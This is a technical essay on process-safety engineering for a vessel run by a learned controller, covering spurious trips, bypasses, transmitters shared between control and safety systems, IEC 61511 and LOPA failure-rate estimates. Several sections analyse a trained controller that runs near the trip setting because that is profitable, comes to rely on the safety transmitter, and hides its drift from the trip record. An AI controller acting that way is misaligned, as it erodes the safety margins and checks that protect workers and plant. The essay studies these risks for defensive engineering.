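Insurance data support the same conclusion. Clarke (2022), in *The Hazards of Transient Operations*, quotes a 2016 analysis of major losses in which 57% were due mainly to failures in operations. Of these, 63% happened during transitions, most often startups, so transitions account for about 36% of all the major losses. CSB also repeats a claim that incidents are five times more frequent during startup than in normal operation, but the claim comes from a 1992 review of property losses and leaves unclear whether the comparison is per hour.

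None of these figures is specific to restarts after a trip. Such a restart may be safer than one after months of maintenance, because nobody has opened the equipment, but it is also unplanned. If each trip on the example vessel leads to 12 hours of shutdown and restart, and those hours are nine times as dangerous as normal ones, 2.2 trips a year raise the plant's overall risk of an incident by about 2%. At 26 bar with an accurate transmitter, 17.8 trips a year raise it by about a fifth. A few extra restarts therefore add only a modest risk, and the steps people take to avoid them may be more dangerous.

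### Filters, delays, higher settings and bypasses

Operators of a plant with two unwanted trips a year will look for ways to prevent them, and a common remedy for noise is a filter that averages the reading over a few seconds. On the example vessel, a simple filter with a time constant of five seconds would cut ten-second noise by about 70% and prevent most of the trips it causes, but it would not correct drift. The filtered reading would also lag five seconds behind a steadily rising pressure. After a blocked outlet, a SIF that normally responds in 10 seconds would take 15, which is half of the 30 seconds available and the most that the usual rule of thumb allows.

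A delay makes the SIF wait until the reading has stayed above 30 bar for a set time. A ten-second delay would filter out short spikes, but it would take up a third of the 30 seconds between the trip setting and the relief valve. It would also prevent very few of the trips caused by drift. When ordinary variation takes the pressure past 29.5 bar, it stays there for about 50 seconds on average, so a delay long enough to outlast most of these rises would exceed the 30 seconds available.

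Delays suit slower processes better. In a refinery steam system described in the refining magazine PTQ, Gould combined the five-minute delay at 280°C with a second, immediate trip at 400°C. The steam levels off at 393°C if only the high-pressure spray fails, so the second trip acts only when all the spray water fails, which is faster and more dangerous. Gould notes that a lower setting for this trip would give the SIF more time in that case, so the 400°C setting is a compromise.

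Raising the trip setting to 30.5 bar would exactly cancel a transmitter error of 0.5 bar, and the SIF would again act at a true pressure of 30 bar. But unless someone lowers the setting again when a technician later recalibrates the transmitter, the SIF will act at 30.5 bar, and the vessel will lose five of its 30 seconds of response time. Recalibrating the transmitter in the first place corrects the error without reducing the response time.

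A plant may also replace a troublesome transmitter with a different model. Yokogawa points out that the new device has its own failure rates, so engineers must recalculate PFDavg and recheck the test interval and the common-cause factor.

Bypassing the SIF reduces reliability the most. Ye warns that frequent spurious trips undermine operators' trust, which may lead them to bypass the function temporarily or permanently. If operators bypass the example SIF for one week a year, it is unavailable about 4% of the time instead of 2%, and hazardous events at 25 bar double. The usual PFDavg calculation would not show this increase because it counts only hidden faults. With a permanent bypass, hazardous events would be about 55 times as frequent as with the SIF in service.

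Operators also have the strongest reason to bypass critical safety devices when they are troubleshooting a startup or shutdown, which are the most dangerous hours. The CSB advises plants never to bypass these devices during such troubleshooting.

Clarke describes how a bypass contributed to the 2004 explosion at the Formosa Plastics plant in Illinois. An interlock kept the bottom valve of each reactor shut while the reactor was under pressure, but the previous owner had added air hoses that let operators override it in an emergency. An operator cleaning one reactor apparently went to the wrong one and used the override to open its bottom valve while it was full of flammable vinyl chloride. Five workers died. The override had nothing to do with spurious trips, but the case shows that people can use a bypass for a purpose its designers never intended.

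### Whether trips teach a controller to keep away

There is a case for leaving trips disruptive. Operators who have to restart the plant after each trip will want more margin, and a learned controller that is penalized for trips should also operate further from the settings. Frequent restarts also give crews practice. Clarke notes that operators on reliable plants may go years without a startup or an emergency, so crews that restart twice a year may be better at restarting.

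On the example vessel, the argument works well if the controller knows the true trip rate. With the earlier figures, each extra bar earns €115,000 a year and each trip costs €200,000. Going from 24 to 25 bar is profitable because it adds only about 0.24 trips a year, which cost €47,000. Going from 25 to 25.5 bar earns another €58,000 a year but adds nearly two trips a year, which cost €390,000. The most profitable pressure is about 24.9 bar, with one trip in six years.

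The same penalty did not move the smoother controller in the earlier example away from 27.9 bar, because its demands came from upsets rather than ordinary variation.

One trip in six years is too little experience for the controller to learn the trip rate from, so most of its training has to happen in simulation. If the simulated transmitter is perfect, the policy will settle at 24.9 bar. On a plant whose transmitter reads 0.5 bar high, that policy would cause 1.3 trips a year instead of 0.16.

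Suppose instead that the controller could learn from the real plant, and that the transmitter reads 0.5 bar low. Trips would become rarer, so the controller would raise the pressure to about 25.4 bar. The recorded trip rate would return to one in six years, but the true pressure would pass 30 bar about 1.3 times a year, and the SIF usually would not respond. Penalizing trips keeps the controller away from the pressure at which the SIF acts, which protects the vessel only if the transmitter is accurate.

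The penalty should exclude component trips, because no choice of pressure can prevent them. It also shouldn't apply to people who shut the plant down themselves. Clarke recommends a culture that doesn't penalize operators for stopping a unit when the situation has become too ambiguous for them to feel comfortable.

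## Transmitters shared by the controller and the safety system

The example vessel has one pressure transmitter for the BPCS and another for the SIS, so a fault in one need not affect the other. *Field Device Sharing Between Control and Safety Systems* (Boudreaux, 2011) reports that many existing plants wire a single transmitter to both systems. This saves instruments, cabling and pipework. But a wrong reading from the shared transmitter can both cause an upset and disable the protection against that upset. A learned controller can create the same problem on a plant with two transmitters if it uses the safety system's reading as an input.

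### A frozen flow reading

Boudreaux describes an accident he heard about from Ed Marszal of the safety consultancy Kenexis. A refinery heater had one transmitter for the flow of hydrocarbons through its tubes. The BPCS used the reading to control the flow, and the SIS used it to shut the heater down if the flow fell too low. In cold weather, the insulation fell off the transmitter's impulse lines, the narrow tubes that connect it to the process. The lines froze and the reading stuck. An operator then lowered the flow setpoint.

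Suppose the flow reading is stuck at 100, the new setpoint is 90 and the trip setting is 60. The controller closes the valve slightly, but the reading stays at 100, so the controller closes it further. The integral term of a PID loop keeps accumulating the error until it shuts the valve completely. The true flow passes 60 on its way to zero, but the SIS still receives a reading of 100 and does not trip. In the real accident, the tubes overheated and there was an explosion.

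The two failures coincide because the control system and the trip respond to the same error. If the example vessel had a single transmitter and it read too low, the controller would cause a demand by closing the outlet to raise the pressure, and the same low reading would disable the SIF, which would not detect the rise. If the transmitter read too high, the controller would lower the pressure and the SIF might trip early, which is safe.

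### What IEC 61511 forbids and permits

In part 1 of IEC 61511, clause 11.2.4 requires the safety instrumented system (SIS) to be separate and independent from an ordinary basic process control system (BPCS) "to the extent that the safety integrity of the SIS is not compromised". The notes to the clause allow the two systems to exchange information, and allow the BPCS to use SIS devices if a BPCS failure can't compromise a safety instrumented function. Clause 11.2.9 requires designers to consider every dependency between the SIS, the BPCS and the other safeguards.

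The main prohibition, in clause 11.2.10, is on sharing a device between the two systems if its failure could both cause a demand on a SIF and make that SIF fail dangerously, unless an analysis has confirmed that the overall risk is acceptable. The first edition, as quoted in Emerson's *Sharing Devices between Control and Safety Instrumented Systems* (2012), mentioned only the demand. The clause numbers have not changed. IEC (2026) still lists the 2016 edition, with a 2017 amendment, as part 1, and Kenexis uses the same numbers in its podcast on the standard.

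Opinions differ on how much analysis is needed to justify sharing a transmitter. Kenexis argues that agreeing in a meeting that the design is "safe enough" doesn't meet the requirement. In its view, a shared device of this kind creates a continuous-mode function, because its failure leads directly to the hazardous event. Kenexis therefore holds that the company must show that the whole loop, including the device, fails less often than the tolerable frequency of that event. It adds that this analysis usually costs more than a second instrument.

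### One transmitter or two

Suppose a transmitter has 10⁻⁶ dangerous undetected failures per hour, or 0.00876 a year, and technicians test it once a year. This is about a fifth of the example SIF's total of 0.04. The transmitter's PFDavg is 0.00438. With separate transmitters and 0.1 demands a year, the SIF misses a demand because of its transmitter

$$0.1 \times 0.00438 = 0.00044 \text{ times a year}$$

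or once in about 2,300 years. If the two systems share the transmitter, every dangerous failure brings its own demand, so the pressure passes 30 bar with the feed still open 0.00876 times a year, or once in 114 years. This is 20 times as often.

The calculation assumes that every dangerous failure soon leads to a demand, but some may not. If a reading sticks exactly at the setpoint, the controller leaves the valve where it is, and the heater in Marszal's story ran normally until someone changed the setpoint. Even if only half the failures led to a demand before the next test, sharing would still cause ten times as many events as separate transmitters. More frequent tests would help with faults that stay harmless for a while, but not with those that cause an upset within minutes.

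For the whole SIF, including its valve, sharing the transmitter raises the event frequency from 0.002 a year to about 0.0103. Suppose the company tolerates one rupture in 10,000 years and the relief valve fails on one demand in 100. The SIF may then miss at most 0.01 demands a year. The shared design narrowly exceeds this limit and fails the test that Kenexis proposes, while the separate design passes at a fifth of the limit.

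The benefit of a separate transmitter also depends on how close the vessel runs to its trip. With the demand rates calculated earlier, the full formula for hazardous events gives these results for the transmitter alone:

| Average pressure | Demands a year | Events a year, separate transmitters | Events a year, shared | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 bar | 0.026 | 0.00011 | 0.0088 | 78 |
| 25 bar | 0.26 | 0.0010 | 0.0088 | 8 |
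| 25.5 bar | 2.2 | 0.0052 | 0.0088 | 1.7 |
| 26 bar | 17.8 | 0.0083 | 0.0088 | 1.1 |

At 26 bar, nearly every transmitter fault leads to a missed trip before the yearly test, whether or not the controller shares the transmitter. A controller that runs the vessel this close to its trip setting therefore removes most of the benefit of the second transmitter, even though it has no connection to that transmitter.

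### Why multiplying the layers goes wrong

Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) multiplies its figures as if the failures were independent. For two failures A and B, the correct rule is

$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A) \times P(B \mid A)$$

where the last term is the probability of B once A has happened. Multiplying by the ordinary probability of B is correct only if A makes no difference to it.

When the controller and the SIF share a transmitter, a failure of that transmitter always fails the SIF too, so the event frequency equals the transmitter's failure rate of 0.00876 a year. An analyst who overlooked the sharing would multiply that rate by a PFDavg of 0.00438 and get 0.000038 events a year, or one in 26,000 years, which is too low by a factor of 228.

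LOPA's rules normally prevent this mistake by not counting a safeguard that shares parts with the cause of the event. Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy, extends the control loop's boundary to everything the loop touches, including the taps in the pipe, the impulse lines and the input module. Two transmitters on the same tap would then still count as sharing parts, because one plug of solid material could block both.

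### Common-cause failures and the beta factor

Separate transmitters can also fail together. IEC 61511 defines common-cause failures as concurrent failures of different devices that result from a single event and are not consequences of each other (Primatech, *Changes in the Second Edition of IEC 61511*, 2017). For example, frost can block two impulse lines. The beta factor β in the voting formulas is the share of failures that are common-cause.

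Suppose the vessel's two transmitters are the same model and β is 5%. Common causes then add

$$0.05 \times 0.00876 = 0.00044 \text{ events a year}$$

which is as many as separate transmitters cause at 0.1 demands a year without common causes. The total is about 0.0009, a tenth of the figure for one shared transmitter. Even with this modest β, a LOPA that multiplied the two transmitter failures would be too low by a factor of 12. In these terms, sharing one transmitter is like having two with a β of 100%.

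The value of β is uncertain. Creef's *Diversity and Independence with Regard to BPCS and SIS Systems* cites a 2015 study by the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, which searched the maintenance notifications of six facilities for dangerous undetected sensor and valve failures that shared a cause, and found more than the usual estimates predicted. Creef works for a safety-system manufacturer and argues against closely integrated systems, but that doesn't affect SINTEF's field data.

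Designers can reduce β by looking for coupling factors, features that expose several devices to the same cause of failure. The SINTEF study lists shared design principles, procedures, environment and staff. Clause 9.4 of the IEC standard requires an assessment of common-cause failures between the BPCS and the safeguards, and a note to clause 9.2.6 gives the example of a control sensor of the same type as the safety sensor.

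### The dispute over three shared transmitters

Many refineries have three transmitters on a critical measurement. The SIS trips if two of the three readings pass the trip setting, and at some plants the BPCS uses the middle reading of the same three for control. Kenexis points out that while all three transmitters are in service, no single failure can both give the controller a false reading and disable the trip.

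The protection fails if two transmitters stick. If two readings are stuck at 24 bar while the third rises correctly to 31, the middle reading is still 24, so the controller does not detect the rise and the SIF has only one vote to trip. The protection also fails if a common cause affects all three transmitters, or if two are awaiting repair and the third sticks. Kenexis recommends using alarms that sound when the readings diverge and repairing transmitters promptly, for example within 72 hours.

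Engineers disagree about whether this is good enough. The safety specialist Paul Gruhn, quoted by Emerson, calls shared field devices "an open invitation for an accident" and says such accidents have happened several times. Len Laskowski, an Emerson specialist quoted by Boudreaux, would consider sharing only with at least three transmitters and thorough analysis. Kenexis says some of its customers accept the remaining risks and others prefer separate instruments.

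The same failure rate and β make it possible to compare the designs. With yearly tests and no alarm for diverging readings, three shared transmitters cause about

$$3\lambda^2\tau + \beta\lambda = 0.00023 + 0.00044 = 0.00067 \text{ events a year}$$

where the first term covers two independent failures between tests and the second covers common causes. With 0.1 demands a year from other causes, the alternatives are:

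| Arrangement | Events a year | One in about |
|---|---|---|
| One shared transmitter | 0.0088 | 114 years |
| One per system, same model | 0.0009 | 1,100 years |
| Three shared, same model | 0.00067 | 1,500 years |
| Three shared, with divergence alarms and 72-hour repairs | 0.00044 | 2,300 years |
| Three for the SIS, a fourth of the same model for control | 0.00045 | 2,200 years |
| Three for the SIS, a fourth with no common causes for control | 0.00003 | 34,000 years |

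These figures partly support the refineries. Three shared transmitters do slightly better than one for each system, and adding a fourth of the same model achieves no more than good alarms and repairs would. The large improvement comes from a fourth transmitter that doesn't fail for the same reasons as the others, although any real instrument would share some causes of failure with them. The table leaves out human errors, such as a technician isolating all three transmitters for a test and forgetting to reconnect them.

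### What a learned controller changes

The accident and the rules above concern conventional control. Claims about how a learned controller could make the problem worse rest mostly on reasoning, but the data links it would use are documented. Boudreaux notes that in some integrated systems the safety logic solver passes its input signals directly to the process controller. The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate* (2017) describes integrated systems as increasingly common. According to Kenexis, most of the data passed between the two systems go from the SIS to the BPCS, for operators to see.

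Readings from safety transmitters may therefore already be in the control system's database when an engineer collects data to train a controller. A simple pressure loop has one measured input, which is easy to find on a drawing, but a learned controller may have hundreds. If the two pressure transmitters almost always agree in the training data, training does little to favor one over the other, and the network may come to rely on both.

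A read-only link doesn't prevent this. It stops the controller from changing anything in the SIS, but the controller still moves the real pressure in response to the SIS's reading. Suppose the controller holds the vessel at what it takes to be 25 bar, and the safety transmitter begins to read 1 bar low, so that the SIF acts at a true pressure of 31 bar. The outcome depends on how much weight the controller gives to that transmitter:

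| Weight on the safety transmitter | True average pressure | Times a year the true pressure reaches 30 bar | Times a year the SIF acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 bar | 0.26 | 0.026 |
| Half | 25.5 bar | 2.2 | 0.055 |
| All | 26 bar | 17.8 | 0.26 |

In the last row, the controller holds the false reading steady at 25 bar while the true pressure rises to 26. The true pressure now reaches 30 bar about every three weeks, but the SIF trips as often as it did when the transmitter was accurate, so the error doesn't show up in the plant's trip record. After a blocked outlet, the SIF has only 20 seconds instead of 30 before the relief valve opens. A conventional controller on a shared transmitter would have the same problem, but engineers would at least know that it shared the transmitter with the SIF.

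The controller may also depend on a safety transmitter that isn't on its list of inputs. A gas flow meter often needs a pressure reading to correct for the gas's density. If the plant takes that reading from the safety transmitter, an error in the reading will change the calculated flow. An engineer who sees only "feed flow" on the list may not notice this dependence.

Soft sensors create a less obvious connection between the two systems. A soft sensor is a model that estimates a quantity from other measurements, for example the vessel's pressure from temperatures, flows and valve positions. It is trained to match readings from a real instrument. If that instrument was the safety transmitter and it read 0.5 bar low throughout the training period, the soft sensor will have learned the same error, so agreement between the two doesn't show that either is right. When a technician later recalibrates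 the transmitter, the soft sensor may make the corrected reading look wrong.

How serious this is depends on whether the soft sensor still relies on the transmitter after training. If it doesn't, an impulse line that freezes later won't affect its estimate, so it can still help detect sudden faults. But if engineers regularly adjust the estimate to match the transmitter, or retrain the model on recent data, the estimate will gradually pick up any new drift too. In a note to clause 11.4.6, IEC mentions calculating a failed sensor's output from other sensors as one possible reason to accept less redundancy. That note refers to physical calculations, and a model trained on the failed sensor's own records would be weaker evidence.

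Clause 11.5.5.6 of the standard rules out artificial intelligence for a logic solver in a SIL 2 function if the plant selects the device based on prior use. The clause applies to the SIS's own computer and doesn't restrict the signals that a learned controller in the BPCS may use.

All these faults leave less time to respond when the plant runs closer to the trip. If a shared pressure transmitter suddenly reads far too low and the controller closes the outlet completely, the pressure rises as it does after a blocked outlet. The relief valve then opens after 51 seconds if the pressure starts at 27.9 bar, compared with 90 seconds from 24 bar. If the reading instead drifts down by 0.2 bar a month and the controller compensates fully, the true pressure takes 30 months to rise from 24 to 30 bar, but less than 11 months from 27.9 bar. A yearly calibration would catch the drift in time if the plant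 started at 24 bar, but might be too late if it started at 27.9 bar.

### Assessing the remedies

The simplest remedy is a separate transmitter for each system, and exida's *Shared Components for SIS & BPCS* (2021) calls sharing "not a good idea" in its full title. The full benefit also requires separate taps and impulse lines. Designers must also keep the safety transmitter's reading out of the learned controller, or both systems will still depend on that transmitter.

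Using instruments with different measuring principles further reduces common-cause failures. Two instruments that sense pressure in different ways are less likely to share a design fault, and one without an impulse line can't fail because of a frozen one. If this cut β from 5% to 1%, common-cause failures would add about 0.00009 events a year instead of 0.00044. However, the plant would have more kinds of equipment to maintain, and a faulty calibration gauge could still affect both instruments.

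Using the median of three readings protects the controller from one bad transmitter, as the calculation for the refineries showed. This works only if the controller receives the median alone. A network that receives all three raw readings might learn to average them or rely mostly on one. The engineer should therefore calculate the median before the data reach the network.

Deviation alarms, which sound when two readings diverge, are cheap and catch many single faults. But a stuck transmitter's reading differs from the others only when the true value moves. The learned controller in the earlier examples held the pressure at 27.9 bar with a standard deviation of 0.03 bar. With an alarm threshold of 1 bar, a transmitter that stuck at 27.9 could go unnoticed for months, until an upset moved the pressure. Very smooth control therefore weakens one of the safeguards that make sharing acceptable.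 One possible remedy is to move the pressure by a few tenths of a bar each week and check that every transmitter shows the change.

Fault-tree analysis replaces LOPA's simple multiplication with a diagram of the combinations of failures that lead to the event. The failure of a shared part appears as a single failure with two effects, so the calculation doesn't treat those effects as independent. *Analysis of a Complex Protection Scheme with Component Sharing between Protection Layers* (2018) applies this method to a batch reactor whose control and safety loops share components. It models the two loops together, adds beta factors and compares test intervals and false-trip rates.

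However, the method depends on an accurate list of connections. Process Improvement Institute warns that nearly everyone who thinks they understand fault trees gets this common-cause analysis wrong, especially the part about human error. For a learned controller, the analyst also needs to know how the controller behaves when each input is wrong, which nobody can read directly from a network's weights.

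An audit of the model's inputs can supply part of that information. Engineers trace every signal, including calculated ones such as the density-corrected flow, to a physical instrument. They also record which instruments provided the target values for training any soft sensors. They can then run the controller in simulation twice with the same disturbances, shifting the safety transmitter's reading by 0.5 bar in the second run. If the controller's moves change, it depends on that transmitter. They must apply the shift at the transmitter so that every signal calculated from its reading changes too.

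A clean audit suggests that the controller doesn't depend on the safety transmitter, but doesn't prove it. A network might ignore that transmitter in normal operation but rely on it during an upset or when the control transmitter fails, so the tests need to include those conditions. Removing the signal and everything calculated from it before training gives more certainty. The audit is the remedy most specific to learned controllers, and it probably costs much less than a new transmitter.

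### When a one-way copy is acceptable

A one-way copy of a safety reading is useful for operator screens, plant records and deviation alarms. These uses are acceptable if a fault in the BPCS can't disturb the original signal. Clause 11.7.4 requires that neither the communication interface nor the BPCS adversely affect any SIF. A few signals normally go from the BPCS to the safety system, and Kenexis names bypasses and resets. A learned controller doesn't need to send either of these, which need protection because an accidental bypass would disable the SIF.

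Using a copy of the safety transmitter's reading for control is harmless if no error in that reading can make the controller cause the hazard. Kenexis gives the example of flow transmitters that are used for control and also protect against backflow. The team that set the reliability targets found that only a failed pump, not a fault in the flow control, could start the backflow. The equivalent check for a learned controller covers everything the controller can move, which may be much more than a single valve.

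A controller that can cause the hazard may also be able to use the copy safely. For the example vessel, the engineer could give the controller only the higher of the two pressure readings. If either transmitter read 1 bar low, the controller would follow the other one and the pressure would stay at 25 bar. The copy would then make the plant safer, because without it the controller would raise the pressure to 26 bar if the control transmitter read 1 bar low.

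This arrangement still needs a deviation alarm and prompt repair, because once the control transmitter fails low, both systems depend on the safety transmitter. It also protects against only one hazard. If the same safety transmitter served a low-pressure trip and read too high, the controller would lower the true pressure and the SIF would fail to detect the drop. A vessel with both high- and low-pressure trips would need a separate instrument for control, or at least three transmitters and their median.

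## How often a learned controller should be assumed to start a hazardous event

A wrong move by the controller can also bring pressure to the trip setting. Engineers must estimate how often this happens before they can decide how reliable the SIF must be. For an ordinary control loop, they nearly always use 0.1 a year, or once in ten years. It isn't obvious that the same figure is right for a learned controller.

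### One row of a layer of protection analysis

Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) handles one scenario at a time. Each scenario fills a row that starts with an initiating event, which is a specific cause with an estimated frequency. After the usual multiplication by the safeguards' failure probabilities, the analyst compares the result with what the company tolerates. For the example vessel, one row looks like this:

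| Initiating event | Frequency | SIF fails | Relief valve fails | Rupture | Company tolerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure loop fails and closes the outlet | 0.1 a year | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00002 a year | 0.0001 a year |

The vessel would rupture once in 50,000 years, which is five times better than the company's limit of once in 10,000. The alarm gets no credit because it uses the same transmitter as the failed loop. The rupture rate would still meet the limit if the loop failed up to 0.5 times a year.

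Most SIFs need several rows in the LOPA, one for each cause of the hazardous event. Beedle (2020), in *Calculating yourself into a corner using LOPA*, works through a vessel that can overfill for two reasons. Its level loop fails 0.1 times a year, and operators fill it by hand twice a year with a one in ten chance of a mistake each time, which adds 0.2 mistakes a year. The analyst adds the results of the two rows to find the SIL that the high-pressure trip needs.

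### The limit in IEC 61511

Under clause 8.2.2, which Kenexis reads out in its podcast on the standard, a company may not assume that a BPCS starts hazardous events less often than 10⁻⁵ times per hour. IEC (2003) set the same limit in the first edition, for any BPCS that does not itself conform to the standard. Converted to years, the limit is

$$10^{-5} \times 8{,}760 = 0.0876 \text{ a year}$$

or once in about 11 years, which companies round to 0.1 a year.

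The number is also the upper limit of the SIL 1 band for a function in continuous mode. A company that claims a lower frequency is therefore claiming SIL 1 performance from its control loop, and Kenexis explains that the company must design, operate and test the loop to the standard's rules. For a learned controller, the company would have to show that a neural network meets rules written for conventional software.

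The clause bars a company from assuming fewer than 0.1 failures a year, but it doesn't make 0.1 a safe assumption for a controller that fails more often.

### The evidence behind 0.1 a year

Many companies take their LOPA figures from a handbook by the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry body. Chastain, Garland and Moock (2022) of Eastman Chemical point out in *Specific Is Better Than General* that a committee often set the handbook's values by consensus because little failure data had been published. They consider many of the values too cautious. The handbook recommends plant data over its own generic values.

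On a site with 200 control loops, 0.1 failures a year for each loop would mean a dangerous failure every two or three weeks. Beedle doubts that many plants see failures that often. After informally questioning LOPA teams and comparing the figure with actual demands on their SIFs, he places 0.1 towards the upper end of what they see. He adds that many failures are gradual, such as when an instrument drifts, so operators often correct them in time.

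Plants may also be undercounting failures. Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026) warn in *Key Issues After 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* that staff often leave out failures that someone corrected before they caused trouble, and failures of components they don't consider part of the loop. Bridges and Dowell, who helped invent the method, put the uncertainty of a typical LOPA figure at a factor of ten in either direction.

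Kenexis agrees that 0.1 a year is pessimistic for hardware but defends it as an allowance for human actions. Operators can switch a loop to manual and leave it there, and companies generally don't require a formal review before someone changes an ordinary control loop. For conventional loops, then, 0.1 a year is a cautious convention that experience broadly supports, but none of that experience comes from learned controllers.

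### Figures for learned controllers

Wen (2023), in *The Digital Divide in Process Safety*, applies LOPA to "human-AI collaboration", but he counts ordinary control and safety systems as AI and concentrates on those. He treats controllers based on machine learning as a separate type that industry was still trying out. His value of 0.01 for a control loop failure is also a probability per demand, not a frequency per year, so his figures can't be used to set how often a learned controller should be assumed to start a hazardous event.

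Standards bodies have started work on AI and functional safety, but they don't offer a number either. ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, covers three uses of AI: inside a safety function, in equipment that a conventional safety function protects, and as a tool for designing safety functions. A learned controller with an ordinary SIS is the second use. The report also distinguishes AI that can affect a safety function indirectly, for example by changing its demand rate, from AI that is too well isolated to do so. By this distinction, a learned controller can affect the SIF even without a wired connection to it.

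This helps a company decide what to examine. But TR 5469 is a technical report, so it contains only guidance. A planned follow-up, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to add requirements. Even so, a general standard could hardly give a failure rate for a policy trained on one plant.

### What counts as a failure

A conventional loop fails when a part breaks or someone sets it up wrongly. A learned controller can bring the vessel to 30 bar in four ways:

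| Cause | Example | Does 0.1 a year cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware fault | The outlet valve sticks shut | Yes |
| Software fault | The controller freezes and repeats an old command | Partly |
| Wrong action in an unfamiliar state | The controller closes the outlet during an upset it never met in training | No |
| Correct pursuit of its objective | The controller holds 25.5 bar because that is profitable | No |

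Failures in unfamiliar states don't behave like worn parts. A policy that always chooses the same action in the same state will make the same mistake every time that state comes back. The frequency therefore depends on how often the plant enters such states. If the vessel enters one four times a year and the policy responds dangerously to one in 20, it starts

$$4 \times 0.05 = 0.2 \text{ events a year}$$

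and this can double if the plant switches to a more variable gas supply, even though nobody has touched the controller.

LOPA has no row for the last cause, because nothing has failed. At 25.5 bar, the earlier model gave 2.2 demands a year, most of them from ordinary variation. An analyst who lists only failures would enter 0.1 a year for the loop and miss demands that are 22 times as frequent. Even a controller that never broke down or misjudged a state would cause them.

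The arithmetic allows an analyst to add a row called "normal operation at 25.5 bar", but teams look for causes by asking what could go wrong, so they can miss this one. The standard is broader, because IEC already required in 2003 that the specification for each SIF state the assumed sources of demand and the demand rate, and a profitable operating pressure is a source of demand.

### Keeping 0.1 or choosing a higher default

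The simplest option is to keep assuming 0.1 failures a year, and there is a reasonable argument for it. According to *Applicability of LOPA Summation on Scenarios with Multiple Bpcs Failure* (2024), a conference poster, sensors and valves fail at least 100 times as often as the logic solver, the computer that runs the loop. A learned controller replaces only the logic. If the old logic accounted for 0.001 of the 0.1 failures a year, a learned controller that erred 20 times as often would raise the total to only about 0.12. If the hardware fails less than 0.1 times a year, as many engineers believe, the total could still be below 0.1.

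However, nobody has measured whether the right multiple is 20 or 2,000. The argument also uses the same allowance twice, since the 0.1 is set cautiously to cover human errors, which still occur after a policy takes over. Retraining may even add to these errors if the company treats it as a routine control-loop change that needs no review.

A company could instead assume a higher figure, such as one dangerous move a year. No standard prescribes this value, but a plant can check it within a few years. On the example vessel, the row then gives 0.0002 ruptures a year, twice the limit. Testing the SIF every six months instead of every year would halve its PFDavg and just bring the row back to the limit, which is little extra work for not having to trust an unproven controller.

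On a larger plant, the policy might appear in 20 scenarios. If each row assumes one event a year, the study implies 20 dangerous moves a year, and a company that believed this would switch the controller off. If one a year is much too high, the company may buy SIFs it doesn't need. Bridges and colleagues warn that such SIFs cause spurious shutdowns, and the restarts carry risks of their own. A default of one a year would still be too low for the vessel at 25.5 bar, because it covers only the controller's errors.

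### What an event-free record can show

Plant data would settle the question if there were enough of it. The earlier calculation for demands on the ENEOS column also works for dangerous moves, if they come at random at a constant rate $r$. After $t$ years without one, the 95% upper bound on the rate follows from

$$e^{-rt} = 0.05 \quad \Rightarrow \quad r = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{t} \approx \frac{3}{t}$$

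| Years without an event | 95% upper bound on the rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3 a year |
| 3 | 1 a year |
| 10 | 0.3 a year |
| 30 | 0.1 a year |

A company therefore needs about 30 event-free years to support the customary figure. One event raises the bound to about 4.7 divided by the number of years, so the company would then need 47 years.

A controller whose true rate is exactly 0.1 a year has only a 5% chance of running for 30 years without an event. To have an even chance of passing this test, a controller needs a true rate of about 0.023 a year, or one event in 43 years, which is about four times better than the claim.

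The record must also include dangerous moves that an operator corrected, such as when the policy closes the outlet at the wrong moment and an operator reopens it before the pressure reaches 30 bar. Bridges and colleagues insist that any figure lower than the published ones be defensible "statistically and in writing", and they note that even 20 years of operation may not be enough for a control loop. If no events occur in 20 years, the upper bound is 0.15 per year.

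Retraining makes the problem worse. The record of the transmitter and the valve remains valid, but the record of the old policy may say little about the new one. Suppose engineers retrain every three months and decide each time to keep a share $w$ of the earlier record. However long the plant runs, the record can never be worth more than

$$0.25 + 0.25w + 0.25w^2 + \dots = \frac{0.25}{1-w} \text{ years}$$

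| Share of the record kept at each retraining | Most it can be worth | Lowest possible bound |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 months | 12 a year |
| 50% | 6 months | 6 a year |
| 90% | 2.5 years | 1.2 a year |
| 99% | 25 years | 0.12 a year |

Even at 99%, the operating record never supports a rate of 0.1 a year. That would take more than 99.1%, and such a precise figure would be hard to justify for a network whose weights have all changed. A company that wants to rely on operating data has to leave the policy unchanged for long periods.

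### Pooling, prior estimates and simulators

Thirty sites that run the same policy collect 30 years of experience in one year. Pooling their data is the most practical way to obtain enough of it, but only if the sites are alike. Suppose 29 of them have a true rate of 0.01 events a year and the last, which has a more variable feed, has a rate of 2. The average is 0.076, which is below the claimed rate of 0.1, although the last site's rate is 20 times the claimed one. There is also a 10% chance that the whole group has no events that year.

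Sites that share a policy share its weaknesses. Suppose the policy responds badly to a kind of cold spell that comes once in ten years, and all 30 sites are in the same region. One year of pooled data has only a one in ten chance of including such a cold spell, so the company has one year of experience with that weakness rather than 30.

Bayesian updating lets engineers combine a short record with what they believed beforehand. In a simple version, the starting estimate is $1/b$ events a year, and after $n$ events in $t$ years it becomes

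$$\frac{1+n}{b+t}$$

| Starting estimate | After 5 years, no events | After 5 years, one event | After 30 years, no events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 a year ($b = 10$) | 0.067 | 0.13 | 0.025 |
| 1 a year ($b = 1$) | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.032 |

The starting estimate hardly matters after 30 years, but after five it changes the answer by a factor of 2.5. Starting from 0.1 has the same effect as adding ten event-free years to the record. Long experience can justify those ten years for a conventional loop, but a new policy has no such experience to justify them.

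Gruhn (2020), in *ISA/IEC 61511 is more than statistical calculations*, proposes a different use of Bayes' theorem. He argues that engineers can learn little about rare events from accident-free years, so they should also take account of warning signs. He compares this to judging a driver who has never crashed but texts while driving. In his example, a safety function has a calculated failure probability of 0.0002. A 1% chance that poor management has left it inoperative raises that probability to about 0.01, 50 times as high.

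With a learned controller, the warning signs might be operators switching it off, large differences between its predictions and the plant's behavior, or a growing number of alarms. These happen much more often than dangerous moves, so a few months of data can reveal a change. It is unclear how much each sign should change the estimate, a weakness Gruhn concedes in his own ratings. Engineers can better justify using these signs to raise the estimate than to lower it.

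Simulators can supply thousands of tests within days. A study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tried this kind of testing on the control system of a test loop in a research reactor. The researchers took accident sequences from the reactor's risk model and simulated the physical conditions in each one. They then ran the control system under those conditions and used the results to estimate the probability that its software would fail.

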